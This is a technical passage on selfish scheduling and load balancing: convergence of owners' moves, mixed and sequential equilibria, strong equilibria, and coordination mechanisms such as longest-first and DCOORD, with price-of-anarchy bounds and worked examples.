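The order can also determine how fair the final assignment is. Suppose tasks of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1 all start on the first of two identical machines. If the small tasks go first, both move to the second machine. The loads are then 4 and 2, and neither owner of a size-2 task would gain by moving. If the large tasks go first, one task of size 2 moves, then one of size 1, and the loads are 3 and 3, which is optimal. The smallest load under smallest-first is therefore lower than the optimum by a factor of 1.5,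 the worst possible for two identical machines. Largest-first does not help if the two large tasks start on one machine and the two small ones on the other, because no owner would gain by moving.

A designer can safely interrupt the process on identical machines, because no single move that benefits its owner can worsen any of the four fairness measures. A move can still hurt other owners, since it increases the load on the machine their tasks are already using. When machine speeds differ, a move can also lower the smallest load.

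### What happens when everyone moves at once

Suppose ten tasks of size 1 are all on the first of two machines. Every owner sees that the second machine is empty and expects that moving would reduce the load on their task's machine from 10 to 1. If they all move at once, the second machine has a load of 10, and in the next round they all move back. As long as this continues, one machine has a load of 10 and the other has a load of 0.

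Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues point out in *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing* that even if each owner looks at a randomly chosen machine before moving, the loads of two machines can keep swapping, with a ratio that tends towards 2 to 1. Suppose the loads are 200 and 100, and each owner looks at one of the two machines at random. About half of the 200 owners on the busier machine look at the other one and move. The loads are then about 100 and 200, and the same thing happens in the opposite direction.

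Owners can avoid moving simultaneously by waiting for random lengths of time before each attempt, as in a model by Goldberg that Even-Dar and colleagues describe. In this model, the expected number of attempts before the assignment is stable is polynomial in the numbers of tasks and machines.

### Moving with a set probability

Berenbrink and colleagues instead let all owners act in the same round but make most of them hold back. Their tasks have equal size and their machines equal speed. In each round, every owner looks at one random machine. If their own machine has load X and the other has a lower load X′, they move with probability

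**1 − X′/X.**

When two machines have loads of 200 and 100, each owner on the busier machine checks the other with probability 1/2 and, if they check it, moves with probability 1/2. About 50 owners therefore move, leaving both loads near 150.

The same holds for any number m of machines. The expected number of owners who move from a machine with load X to one with a smaller load X′ is X · (1/m) · (1 − X′/X), or (X − X′)/m. After adding up these flows, the expected load of every machine in the next round is the average load. If everyone else follows the rule, an owner expects the same load everywhere and has no reason to break the rule.

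The actual number of moves varies around its expectation, so some imbalance remains. On two machines, if one has y tasks more than the average, the expected number of moves is y, and the random error is at most about √y. An excess of a million tasks typically shrinks to about 1,000, then 32, then 6, then 2. The number of rounds needed to get close to balance therefore grows only like log log n. Berenbrink and colleagues prove this bound for up to n^(1/3) machines, where "close" means all load ratios are within any fixed percentage of 1.

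Reaching exact balance takes longer, and how much longer depends on whether owners may make moves that gain them nothing. Suppose there are as many machines as tasks, so the only stable assignment gives each machine one task. An owner who is alone on a machine and looks at an empty one moves there with probability 1, despite gaining nothing. Several owners may then land on the same machine, which undoes the progress. If these moves are allowed, the expected time grows exponentially with √m. If owners move only when the other load is lower by at least 2, the expected time is at most of order log log n + m⁴.

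Under this rule, the number of rounds needed must depend somewhat on the number of machines, m. Suppose one machine has two tasks, one has none and the others have one each. Nothing changes until one of the two owners sharing a machine happens to look at the empty one, which takes about m/2 rounds.

Simultaneous moves can also make the loads less even, unlike single moves. Suppose two machines have loads of 3 and 1, and each owner on the busier machine moves with probability 1/3. The loads become 2 and 2 with probability 12/27, but with probability 1/27 all three owners move and the loads become 0 and 4. Berenbrink and colleagues prove only that the expected sum of squared deviations from the average load does not rise.

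Owners can settle faster when they know more about the machines' loads. In Even-Dar and Mansour's *Fast Convergence of Selfish Rerouting*, owners move only from machines with above-average loads to machines with below-average loads. The expected number of rounds is of order log log n + log m, but each owner has to know whether their machine's load is above the average. Under the rule of Berenbrink and colleagues, an owner needs to know only the load of their own machine and that of one other.

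### Owners who see only neighbouring machines

In a large network, an owner may be able to move only to machines directly connected to the current one. *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing with Weights and Speeds* (Adolphs and Berenbrink, 2011) studies a similar rule for this case, in which the probability of moving depends on the difference between the two machines' loads. An assignment then counts as stable if no owner would gain by moving to a neighbouring machine.

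The table gives the order of growth of their bounds for n equal tasks on m machines of equal speed. The last column gives the bounds when the starting assignment is already nearly stable.

| Network | Rounds until nearly stable | Rounds until stable |
|---|---|---|
| Every machine connected to every other | ln(n/m) | m² |
| Ring or path | m² · ln(n/m) | m³ |
| Mesh or torus | m · ln(n/m) | m² |
| Hypercube | ln(m) · ln(n/m) | m · ln²(m) |

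On a ring, surplus tasks have to travel past many machines, so balancing takes much longer than in a fully connected network. The results in the middle column also require many tasks. With ten machines of equal speed, there must be at least 152,000 tasks to guarantee that no owner can cut their cost by more than roughly 10 per cent.

When task sizes differ, Adolphs and Berenbrink let an owner move only if the owner of a task of the largest possible size would also gain from that move. This prevents large tasks from overshooting but also stops owners of small tasks from making moves that would help them. The process therefore guarantees only an approximately stable assignment.

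### Choosing at random without seeing the loads

So far, owners have reacted to loads they can see. If they must all choose at the same time, they may pick their machines at random. Their probabilities form a *mixed equilibrium* if no owner can lower the expected load on the machine they use by changing their own probabilities.

If there are m identical machines and m tasks of size 1, and every owner picks each machine with probability 1/m, then any one owner faces an expected load of (m − 1)/m from the others on every machine. The expected load on the owner's machine, including their own task, is therefore 1 + (m − 1)/m whichever machine they pick, so nobody has a reason to change. Uniform random choice is an equilibrium on identical machines for any task sizes, because the other tasks put the same expected load on every machine.

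The smallest load is 1 if every owner picks a different machine and 0 otherwise. Of the mᵐ equally likely outcomes, m! have all owners on different machines. The expected smallest load is thus m!/mᵐ, while the optimum is 1, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the price of anarchy for mixed equilibria is at least

**mᵐ/m!.**

| Machines and tasks | Chance that no machine is idle | Loss in the smallest load | Loss in the largest load |
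|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 22% | 4.5 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 26 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 0.036% | 2,756 | 2.75 |

Each additional machine multiplies the loss in the smallest load by a factor that approaches e, about 2.72. The loss in the largest load is far smaller, because it is rare for many owners to pick the same machine. In mixed equilibria on identical machines, its worst case grows only in proportion to log m / log log m, where m is the number of machines.

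For two machines, Chen and colleagues prove that the expected smallest load is always at least half the optimum. Suppose no task has more than a 3/4 chance of being on the busier machine. Each task then contributes at least a quarter of its size to the expected smallest load, so that load is at least a quarter of the total size, while the optimum is at most half the total. If some task has a higher chance of being on the busier machine, an inequality by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou for the expected largest load gives the same factor of 2.

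Owners who choose machines at random all face the same expected load, but their actual loads can differ. With three owners and three machines, each owner's expected load is 5/3. Most often, two owners share a machine with a load of 2, the third has a machine with a load of 1, and one machine is idle. If the owners could then see the loads, one of the two sharing would move to the idle machine. The huge loss in the table therefore arises only if owners must keep their first choice. If they can move one at a time until no one can gain by moving alone, the guarantee of 1.7 applies again.

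Random choice is also much less harmful when there are many small tasks. If 10,000 owners of unit tasks choose among ten machines at random, the expected smallest load is about 950, which is 5 per cent below the optimum of 1,000.

### Owners who choose one after another

Owners may also arrive in sequence, see what earlier owners chose, and be unable to switch machines later. Their best choice depends on what they want to minimize. If each machine runs its tasks in order of arrival and owners care only about when their own task finishes, later arrivals don't affect them, so they choose the least loaded machine. If owners instead want to minimize the final load of the machine they choose, they can sometimes do better by choosing a busier machine to influence where later owners go.

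Suppose tasks of sizes 2, 1 and 3 arrive in that order at two machines, and the first is already on machine A. If the second owner takes the empty machine B, the loads are 2 and 1, so the third owner also joins B and raises its load to 4. If the second owner joins A instead, the third takes B, and both loads are 3. A second owner who thinks ahead therefore joins the busier machine and ends up with a load of 3 instead of 4. In this example, thinking ahead also balances the loads, but it leaves the first owner on a machine with a load of 3 instead of 2.

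When all owners reason backwards in this way from the last choice, the result is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. The *sequential price of anarchy* compares the worst such outcome with the optimum. Chen and Huang report that Hassin and Yovel found a value of

**2 − 1/m**

for the largest load on m identical machines. Chen and Huang show that the worst-case factor is the same if owners always take the least loaded machine.

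In the worst case for this greedy behaviour on m machines, m(m − 1) tasks of size 1 arrive before a task of size m. On three machines, the six small tasks spread out evenly, and a task of size 3 then brings the loads to 5, 2 and 2. The optimal loads are 3, 3 and 3, so the loss is 5/3, which exceeds the worst loss of 3/2 for stable assignments. If the owners could still move their tasks, two of those with small tasks would leave the busiest machine, and all loads would be 3.

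A designer who controls the order of arrival should let owners choose in order of task size, largest first. If each owner then takes the least loaded machine, together they carry out the longest-first algorithm, and the worst loss on three machines falls to 1.22.

Sequential choice has a more mixed effect on unrelated machines. In the earlier example of two tasks with different favourite machines, the bad stable assignment no longer arises, because the first owner takes their favourite machine and the second then does the same. With more owners, foresight can itself lead to bad assignments. *Sequential Solutions in Machine Scheduling Games* (Giessler, Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2016) disproves a conjecture that the loss on two unrelated machines never exceeds 3. It constructs instances with 3k − 1 owners and a loss of k + 2, in which owners break ties unfavourably. The loss is 4 for five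 owners and 12 for 29.

Giessler and colleagues also ask how much an authority can achieve by choosing only the order. On two unrelated machines, a fixed order can keep the loss for n owners to at most n/2 + 1. The authority first computes an optimal assignment, then calls the owners assigned to the machine with fewer tasks, followed by the others. If it can decide who goes next after seeing each choice, it can always bring about the optimum on two machines, but with three the loss can still be at least 3/2. If the authority could instead propose an assignment that owners would leave only for an individual gain, it could achieve the optimum with any number of machines.

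### Work that passes through several stages

Chen and Huang extend greedy choice to tasks that must go through several stages in a fixed order, like cars that go from welding to painting to assembly. The machines within a stage are identical, but speeds and numbers of machines can differ between stages. On arriving at a stage, each owner takes the least loaded machine, and every machine runs its tasks in order of arrival. If M is the number of machines in the largest stage, the time until all work is done can be between

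**2 − 1/M and 3 − 1/M**

times the optimum in the worst case.

The lower value comes from the instance above, placed at the largest stage, with all other stages so fast that they take no time. The upper value combines two delays:

- Each stage adds at most 2 − 1/M times the running time of the largest task there. Even in the optimal schedule, this task must pass through every stage, so these delays add up to at most 2 − 1/M times the optimum.
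- The rest of the bound is at most the time that the stage with the least total speed needs for all the work. No schedule can be faster than this, so it adds at most 1 times the optimum.

The number of stages doesn't appear in the bound, so a long production line has the same guarantee as a short one.

When tasks pass through several stages, greedy choices can hurt the owners who make them. In an example by Chen and Huang, tasks of sizes 10 and 1 pass through one machine of speed 1, then a stage with two machines of speed 5, then one machine of speed 0.1. If the large task goes first, the small one overtakes it in the second stage and occupies the last machine for 10 units of time, so the large task finishes at 121.2. If the large task's owner lets the small one go first, the last machine is free when the large task reaches it, and the large task finishes at 113. The small task also finishes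 earlier, at 11.2 instead of 21.2. The worst possible loss when all owners plan ahead in this way is still unknown.

### Groups that move together

An assignment is a *strong equilibrium* if no group of owners can change machines together so that every member gains. Every strong equilibrium is stable, because a group may consist of a single owner.

Any assignment with the lexicographically smallest list of loads is a strong equilibrium, so at least one always exists. To see why, suppose a group could leave such an assignment with a gain for every member. Let H be the highest load, before the move, among the machines that members leave or join.

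1. A machine that new members join has a load below what those members paid before, so its load is now below H.
2. A machine that only loses tasks has a lower load than before, so its load is also below H.
3. All the affected machines now have loads below H, although at least one had a load of exactly H. The sorted list has become lexicographically smaller, which contradicts the choice of assignment.

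The argument works for all four types of machine. The assignment with the lexicographically smallest list also minimizes the largest load, so a designer with that goal can propose an assignment that is both optimal and safe from group moves. This assignment may not be best by other measures. In example B, its loads are 18, 18 and 13, while another stable assignment raises the smallest load to 15.

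The worst strong equilibrium can be as bad as the worst stable assignment. Suppose four machines hold two tasks of size 4, one task of size 4, another task of size 4, and four tasks of size 1, respectively. The loads are 8, 4, 4 and 4, although putting one task of each size on every machine would give four loads of 5. No group can improve on this:

- The owners who are alone with a task of size 4 can never pay less than 4.
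- The two owners who share can gain only on the machine with the small tasks, and only if some of those tasks leave.
- The owners of the small tasks can gain only on the first machine, and only if both large tasks leave it. These would then have to share again.

The largest load is 8/5 of the optimum, which is also the worst ratio for any stable assignment on four identical machines. The task sizes matter here as well as the loads. If two tasks of size 4 share one machine and each of the other three machines holds four tasks of size 1, the loads are again 8, 4, 4 and 4. But now the two large tasks can move to different machines while three small ones take their place. The owners of the large tasks then face loads of 6 and 7 instead of 8, and the owners of the three small tasks that moved face a load of 3 instead of 4.

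Chen, Penna and Xu compare the worst losses in the largest load with and without group moves.

| Machines | Owners move only alone | Groups can also move |
|---|---|---|
| m identical | 2m/(m + 1) | 2m/(m + 1) |
| m related | of order log m / log log m | of order log m / (log log m)² |
| Two, with tasks 5 times slower away from their favourite | 5.03 | 1.2 |
| m unrelated | infinite | m |

Group moves help most when different machines suit different tasks, because two owners can then swap machines and both gain. On identical machines, a swap can't benefit both owners because it leaves the sum of the two loads unchanged, so if one owner ends up with a lower load than before, the other must end up with a higher one.

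## Scheduling rules on each machine

A designer can let every owner choose a machine and still change the outcome by fixing how each machine runs its tasks. *Coordination Mechanisms*, by Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati, introduced this approach. A *coordination mechanism* is a set of scheduling rules, one for each machine, that the designer announces before knowing the tasks. Each machine's schedule may depend only on the tasks on that machine. Without this condition, the designer could punish every departure from the optimal assignment, which would amount to central control. A rule may hold back a finished task but cannot make a machine faster, and the price of anarchy still compares the result with the best assignment without such delays.

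### Five rules

An owner's cost is now the time when their own task finishes. The table gives this cost for a task of size p on a machine of speed 1 with load L. The last column applies each rule to a machine with tasks of sizes 1, 2 and 3.

| Rule | Owner's cost | Costs for sizes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All finish together | L | 6, 6, 6 |
| Shortest-first | p plus the sizes of all smaller tasks | 1, 3, 6 |
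| Longest-first | p plus the sizes of all larger tasks | 6, 5, 3 |
| Random order | (L + p)/2 on average | 3.5, 4, 4.5 |
| Equal time-sharing | the sum of min(p, p′) over all tasks on the machine, where p′ is each task's size | 3, 5, 6 |

The earlier results on free choice assume that all tasks on a machine finish together. A machine does this by giving each task time in proportion to its size. Under equal time-sharing, every unfinished task gets the same share. In the example, each task has a third of the machine until time 3, when the smallest finishes. The other two then have half each until time 5, when the middle one finishes, and the largest finishes at time 6. Cohen and colleagues note that many operating systems, including Unix and Windows, share time equally. Neither equal time-sharing nor random order requires the machine to know the task sizes.

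Shortest-first and longest-first also need a way to order tasks of equal size, such as alphabetical order by owner's name. Unless stated otherwise, this order is the same on every machine.

### The largest load under each rule

The table gives the price of anarchy for the largest load on m machines. Most entries come from *Coordination Mechanisms for Selfish Scheduling* (Immorlica, Li and colleagues, 2006) and from Cohen and colleagues, who added equal time-sharing. The range for longest-first on related machines is a later result by Kovács that Christodoulou and colleagues quote.

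| Rule | Identical | Related | Restricted | Unrelated | Do single moves always end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All finish together | 2 − 2/(m + 1) | order log m / log log m | order log m / log log m | infinite | Yes |
| Shortest-first | 2 − 1/m | order log m | order log m | m/2 to m | Yes |
| Longest-first | 4/3 − 1/(3m) | 1.54 to 1.58 | order log m | infinite | Not on unrelated machines |
| Random order | 2 − 2/(m + 1) | order log m / log log m | order log m / log log m | m − 1 to 2m − 1 | Not on three or more unrelated machines |
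| Equal time-sharing | 2 − 1/m | order log m | order log m | order m | Yes, even if groups move |

If every sequence of single moves ends, a stable assignment exists. Caragiannis (2018) reports in *Efficient coordination mechanisms for unrelated machine scheduling* that longest-first may leave no stable assignment on unrelated machines. For random order, Cohen and colleagues give an example with four tasks on three unrelated machines in which the owners return to their starting assignment after eight moves, each benefiting the owner who makes it. A stable assignment may still exist despite such a cycle, and Caragiannis lists its existence under random order as an open question.

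Fixed orders also make owners settle quickly. Under longest-first on identical machines, the largest task always runs first, so its owner is unaffected by anyone else's choice. Once that owner has chosen, the owner of the next largest task can pick a machine that will remain their best choice whatever the others do, and so on. Immorlica and colleagues prove that n owners settle within n rounds if each can make one best move per round, in any order. The result covers shortest-first on all four machine types and longest-first on all but unrelated machines. For 1,000 owners, this means at most a million moves. With the same number of owners on 11 identical machines, the worst case exceeded 13 trillion moves when all tasks on a machine finished together and owners of small tasks moved first.

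### Longest-first as a rule

Suppose two identical machines run the tasks from the earlier example, of sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, longest first. The owners of the 3s choose different machines and finish at time 3. Two owners of 2s then finish at time 5, one on each machine, and the last finishes at time 7. A planner running the longest-first algorithm would get the same loads, 7 and 5, the larger of which is 7/6 of the optimum.

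The optimal assignment, which puts the 3s together for loads of 6 and 6, is not stable under this rule. The second 3 finishes at time 6, but its owner could move it to the other machine, where it would run before all the 2s and finish at time 3. If all tasks on the same machine finish together instead, both assignments are stable.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that, except on unrelated machines, the stable assignments under this rule are exactly those that the central longest-first algorithm can return. On identical machines, this algorithm produces the same loads however ties are broken, so all stable assignments of the same tasks have the same loads, up to renaming the machines. The price of stability therefore equals the price of anarchy. A designer who adopts longest-first gets a better guarantee for the worst stable assignment but gives up the chance of proposing an optimal one.

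The bound of 4/3 − 1/(3m) also follows directly from stability. Let C be the time when the last task finishes, p that task's size, and OPT the smallest possible maximum load.

1. As in the proof for the central algorithm, ignore all later tasks, so that this one is the smallest.
2. Its owner would not finish earlier elsewhere, so every machine has at least C − p of other work. The total work is therefore at least m(C − p) + p. It is also at most m · OPT, which gives C ≤ OPT + (1 − 1/m)p.
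3. If p is at most OPT/3, this is at most (4/3 − 1/(3m)) · OPT, as required.
4. If p is larger than OPT/3, no machine in the optimal assignment can have three of these tasks. Suppose that C were still larger than OPT. Every machine would then have more than OPT − p of other work.
5. Suppose k machines have this work in a single task. Each of these k tasks is too large to share a machine in the optimal assignment, so the optimal assignment has room for at most k + 2(m − k) tasks.
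6. The stable assignment has at least two other tasks on each of the remaining m − k machines, plus the last task itself. This makes at least k + 2(m − k) + 1 tasks, which is a contradiction. C is therefore at most OPT.

Step 2 also explains the weaker bound of 2 − 1/m. The last task's owner could move it to another machine and finish no later than that machine's load plus p, even if the task had to wait for all the work there. The inequality therefore holds for any order, and since p is at most OPT, C is at most (2 − 1/m) · OPT. *Scheduling Games with Machine-Dependent Priority Lists* (2019) shows that this bound applies on identical machines even if every machine has its own order. On other types of machines, a stable assignment may not exist when the orders differ.

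Christodoulou and colleagues first consider two machines, one that runs the shortest tasks first and one that runs the longest first. These rules always give the optimum for up to three tasks, but not for four. With sizes 21, 20, 10 and 9, the owner of the 21 chooses the longest-first machine and the other owners choose the shortest-first machine, so the loads are 21 and 39 instead of 30 and 30. They conjecture that no coordination mechanism can improve on 4/3 − 1/(3m).

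Their version of longest-first also prevents owners from choosing at random. If m owners of equal tasks don't care which of m machines they get, they may choose at random and some may end up on the same machine. The designer can avoid this by adding tiny delays so that every finishing time on machine 1 ends in the digit 1, every finishing time on machine 2 ends in 2, and so on. For example, a task that would finish at time 1.362 on machine 8 is released to its owner at 1.368. No owner is then indifferent between two machines, and only one stable assignment remains.

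### Why shortest-first balances less well

Under shortest-first, the small tasks settle first and spread out evenly. A large task then goes on top of them, and no small tasks are left to fill the gaps on the other machines. Under longest-first, the small tasks settle last and fill those gaps.

In the earlier example with three identical machines, six tasks of size 1 and one of size 3, the two rules lead to these outcomes:

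| Rule | Loads | Finishing times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-first | 5, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 5 | 2.00 |
| Longest-first | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.14 |

Shortest-first gives a lower average finishing time because each task delays those behind it, and a short task delays them less. *Inner Product Spaces for MinSum Coordination Mechanisms* (Cole, Correa and colleagues, 2010) reports that on identical machines, every stable assignment under this rule has the lowest possible average finishing time. The price of anarchy for the average is therefore 1, although for the largest load it approaches 2.

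If some owners' time matters more than others', the corresponding rule sorts tasks by size divided by importance. Kashaev (2025), in *Price of Anarchy for Congestion and Scheduling Games via Vector Fitting*, measures cost by weighted average finishing time and gives this rule a price of anarchy of about 1.21 on identical machines and 4 on unrelated ones. On unrelated machines, sharing each machine's time in proportion to importance lowers the price of anarchy to 2.618, and a suitably weighted random order lowers it to at most 2.133.

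Equal time-sharing helps even though, for a given assignment, it makes tasks finish later than shortest-first does. Cole and colleagues explain that sharing adds to each task's finishing time the delay that the task would cause others under shortest-first. In the example with sizes 1, 2 and 3, the task of size 2 finishes at time 3 under shortest-first and delays the task of size 3 by 2 units. Under equal time-sharing, it finishes 2 units later, at time 5. Owners therefore have more reason to choose machines where their tasks cause others little delay.

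### When some machines are closed to some tasks

On restricted machines, ordering rules do worse than letting all tasks finish together, because owners at the front of a queue have no reason to leave a crowded machine. Immorlica and colleagues show this with an example whose eight-machine version has eight tasks of size 1. Task 1 can run on any machine, task 2 on all but the last, and so on down to task 8, which can run only on machine 1. Every machine runs its tasks in numerical order.

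In one stable assignment, tasks 1 to 4 are on machines 1 to 4, tasks 5 and 6 are on machines 1 and 2, and tasks 7 and 8 are on machine 1. Machine 1 has a load of 4, and half of the machines are idle. Task 1 could run on an idle machine, but it already finishes at time 1. If all tasks on a machine finished together, task 1 would finish at time 4, and its owner would move it to an idle machine. Task 5 would finish sooner on an idle machine, but it can use only the first four machines. Reversing the assignment, with task 1 on machine 8 and task 8 on machine 1, would give every machine a load of 1. Each doubling of the number of machines raises the largest load by 1.

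### Unrelated machines and what a rule may know

In the earlier example of two tasks with different favourite machines, each task takes time 1 on its favourite and s on the other. If both are on the wrong machine, neither owner gains by moving under longest-first, because a task moved to its favourite machine would run after the task of length s and finish at time s + 1. Under shortest-first, it would run first and finish at time 1.

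Under shortest-first on m unrelated machines, the largest load at equilibrium is at most m times the optimum. Suppose we add the tasks in the order in which they finish. Each task raises the largest load by at most its shortest running time, because its owner could have chosen the machine that runs it fastest. These shortest times add up to at most m times the optimum, because the optimal assignment must fit at least that much work on m machines.

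A rule is *strongly local* if it uses only the running times of its machine's tasks on that machine, and their names to break ties. It is *local* if it may also use those tasks' running times on other machines. All five rules above are strongly local. Azar, Jain and Mirrokni prove in *(Almost) Optimal Coordination Mechanisms for Unrelated Machine Scheduling* that no strongly local ordering rule can guarantee a factor below m/2, so shortest-first is within a factor of 2 of the best such rule.

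With three machines, their instance has ten tasks. Every task takes 1/2 on machines 1 and 2 and 1 on machine 3, if it can run there.

| Tasks | Machines they can use | A good assignment | Every stable assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 or 2 | all on 1 | two on 1, two on 2 |
| Four | 2 or 3 | all on 2 | two on 2, two on 3 |
| Two | 3 only | both on 3 | both on 3 |

The good assignment gives every machine a load of 2, while the stable ones have loads of 1, 2 and 4. All tasks on a machine take equally long there, so a strongly local rule can only order them by name. The tasks are named so that machines 2 and 3 give priority to tasks that the good assignment would put on the previous machine. The two tasks that can run only on machine 3 therefore have to wait for two tasks that would run twice as fast on machine 2.

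### Ordering tasks by inefficiency

A local rule can make each machine run last the tasks that would run faster elsewhere. Azar and colleagues define a task's *inefficiency* on a machine as its running time there divided by its shortest running time on any machine. Each machine runs its tasks in order of increasing inefficiency. In the instance above, machine 3 then starts with the two tasks that can run only there, and every task finishes by time 3.

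For m machines, the price of anarchy under this rule is at most

**2 log₂ m + 4.**

For 1,024 machines, this bound is 24, while every strongly local ordering rule can be at least 512 times worse than optimal. The proof is based on how much work remains at times 0, 2 · OPT, 4 · OPT and so on, where each task's work is its shortest running time.

1. Pick one of these times, T, and a machine. Among the tasks still unfinished at T, take those that the optimal assignment puts on this machine. Let f be the lowest inefficiency that any of them has there.
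2. The owner of that task would need at most OPT on this machine and still doesn't move there. Up to time T − OPT, the machine must therefore be busy with tasks of inefficiency at most f.
3. Between T − 2 · OPT and T − OPT, it completes at least OPT/f of work. The unfinished tasks from step 1 contain at most OPT/f of work, because the optimal assignment runs them on this machine within OPT, at inefficiency f or more.
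4. Adding up over all machines, the work completed in the last 2 · OPT is at least as much as the work that remains. The remaining work therefore at least halves in each such period.
5. After log₂ m periods, rounded up, at most OPT of work remains. Every remaining owner could then finish on their fastest machine within another 2 · OPT.

No local ordering rule can do better than order log m. Caragiannis notes that the original proof of this lower bound had an error, which Fleischer and Svitkina repaired. The larger problem is that ordering by inefficiency may leave no stable assignment, in which case a bound on stable assignments has nothing to apply to.

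### Rules that always leave a stable assignment

Several later mechanisms solve this problem by deliberately delaying some tasks. The table gives each mechanism's worst-case loss, measured by when the last task finishes. A mechanism that needs names treats some owners differently only because of who they are.

| Mechanism | Price of anarchy | Stable assignment always exists | Needs names |
|---|---|---|---|
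| Azar and colleagues, ordering by inefficiency | order log m | No | Yes |
| Azar and colleagues, second mechanism | at most order log² m | Yes | Yes |
| Caragiannis, ACOORD | order log m | Yes | Yes |
| Caragiannis, BCOORD | order log m / log log m | Unknown | No |
| Caragiannis, CCOORD | at most order log² m | Yes | No |
| Caragiannis and Fanelli, DCOORD | at most order log m | Yes | No |

Caragiannis and Fanelli (2016), in *An almost ideal coordination mechanism for unrelated machine scheduling*, also prove that DCOORD has a constant price of stability. Some stable assignment is within a fixed factor of the optimum, however many machines there are, so a designer who can propose an assignment does far better than the worst case. They cite Abed and Huang's result that no deterministic mechanism can have a price of anarchy below the order of log m / log log m, which leaves little room for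 improvement.

Suppose a task has running time t on its machine and a shortest running time of q on any machine, and let L be the machine's load including this task. For a whole number d of at least 2, DCOORD releases the task at time

**[(d · (L^(d+1) − (L − t)^(d+1)) + t^(d+1)) / ((d + 1) · q)]^(1/d).**

This is always at least L · (t/q)^(1/d) and at most d^(1/d) times that amount. An owner therefore faces roughly the load of the machine, increased if the task is inefficient there.

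Moves eventually end under this formula. To see why, suppose each machine contributes d · L^(d+1), plus t^(d+1) for each of its tasks, all divided by d + 1, to a sum. Each task then adds the formula's numerator, divided by d + 1, to that sum. An owner therefore gains by moving exactly when the sum falls, so no assignment can occur twice.

In the example with two favourite machines, let s = 10 and d = 2. An owner alone on the wrong machine waits until time 31.6, although the task needs only 10. They would finish at 14.9 on their favourite machine, even with the other task still there, so they move. The other owner then moves too, and both finish at time 1. The threat of a delay corrects the assignment, and neither owner is delayed in the end. In other instances, owners may face some delay even in a stable assignment.

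### What the rules do for the smallest load

Researchers who study coordination mechanisms judge rules by the largest load on any machine or by average finishing times. Kleiman studied the smallest load, but only for owners who want to minimize the total load of their machine. There seems to be no published bound on the smallest load for the ordering rules or equal time-sharing, though for identical machines the worst losses follow from earlier results.

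| Rule | Worst loss in the smallest load, m identical machines |
|---|---|
| All finish together, random order | up to 1.7 |
| Longest-first | (4m − 2)/(3m − 1), always below 4/3 |
| Shortest-first, equal time-sharing | m |

Random order does not change owners' choices on identical machines, so the bound of 1.7 still applies. Under longest-first, the stable assignments are the ones the central algorithm produces, so they have the same guarantees, including a load ratio within a factor of 1.4 of the best. A designer who wants near-equal loads on identical machines therefore has good reason to prefer longest-first.

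An example for the last row has three machines and tasks of sizes 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1. Under both rules, it is stable for two machines to have a 3 and a 1 each and for the third to have only a 1. The smallest load is then 1 when it could be 3. The loss cannot exceed m. Suppose we set aside the task that finishes last on each machine except the least busy one. Its owner does not want to move to the least busy machine, so the other work on the task's current machine is at most the smallest load ℓ. The tasks not set aside therefore total at most mℓ. In any assignment, at least one machine has none of the m − 1 tasks set aside, so its load is at most mℓ.

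On related machines, once the speed ratio exceeds 2, none of the five rules can guarantee any fraction of the best possible smallest load. In the earlier example with speeds 1 and 3 and two tasks of size 3, both owners finish by time 2 on the fast machine under any of the rules. Either would finish at time 3 on the slow machine, so it stays empty. Up to a ratio of 2, if the machines use longest-first and tiny delays on the faster ones settle ties in favour of slower ones, the factor of 2 that Epstein and colleagues proved for the central algorithm applies to every stable assignment. For two machines at a speed ratio of 1.9, this reduces the worst loss from 10.5 to at most 2.

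When some tasks cannot use some machines, the loss can be infinite under all five rules. In the earlier example with machines A, B and C and three tasks of size 1, C can remain idle, although under shortest-first and longest-first this also requires an unlucky order of names.

### Who has to wait

Two rules can lead to the same loads yet treat owners very differently. When tasks of sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 share two identical machines, putting 3, 2 and 2 on one machine and 3 and 2 on the other is stable under all five rules for some choice of task names.

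| Rule | Costs of 3, 2, 2 | Costs of 3, 2 | Average | Are loads of 6 and 6 also stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All finish together | 7, 7, 7 | 5, 5 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Shortest-first | 7, 2, 4 | 5, 2 | 4.0 | No |
| Longest-first | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5 | 4.6 | No |
| Random order | 5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4, 3.5 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Equal time-sharing | 7, 6, 6 | 5, 4 | 5.6 | Yes |

Under longest-first, the owners of the size-3 tasks wait for nobody, while every owner of a size-2 task waits for at least 3 units of other people's work. On identical machines, no task starts before a larger one under this rule. Lee and colleagues consider envy justified when the envied owner has a larger task, so the rule that balances load best of the five causes the envy they want to prevent. Under shortest-first, no task starts later than a larger one, which avoids this envy but can lower the smallest load to 1/m of the optimum.

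Owners of equal tasks can also finish at very different times under an ordering rule. If 100 tasks of size 1 run on ten identical machines, the first ten owners finish at time 1 and the last ten at time 10, and the order depends only on names. None of the works above bounds this inequality. With more tasks per machine, the ratio between the latest and earliest finishing times grows without limit.

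However, equal treatment would not help anyone in this example. If all tasks on a machine finished together, all 100 owners would have a cost of 10. A designer can instead run the tasks one after another in a new random order for each batch, which gives every owner an expected cost of 5.5.

Caragiannis and Fanelli call a mechanism *anonymous* if it does not use the tasks' names. Under DCOORD, two owners on the same machine have equal costs if their tasks have the same running time there and the same shortest running time across all machines. Owners of such tasks on different machines may have different costs because the machines' loads may differ.

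### Owners who care about their rank

Some owners care about finishing before their competitors, not about the exact time they finish. In high-frequency trading, for example, only the first trade may earn a profit. Lavie and Tamir (2025), in *Coordination Mechanisms with Rank-Based Utilities*, study owners who want the best possible rank among all finishing times and prefer an earlier finish only when their rank would be the same. Owners who finish at the same time each receive the average of their ranks.

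When owners care about their rank, even two tasks of size 1 on two identical machines can have no stable assignment. Suppose both machines run Ann's task before Bob's. If they share a machine, Ann has rank 1 and Bob rank 2, so Bob moves to the other machine. Both now finish at time 1 and have rank 1.5. Ann then follows Bob, because she still finishes at time 1 but delays him and regains rank 1. Bob moves away again, and the cycle repeats. If owners cared only about their finishing times, Ann would have no reason to follow.

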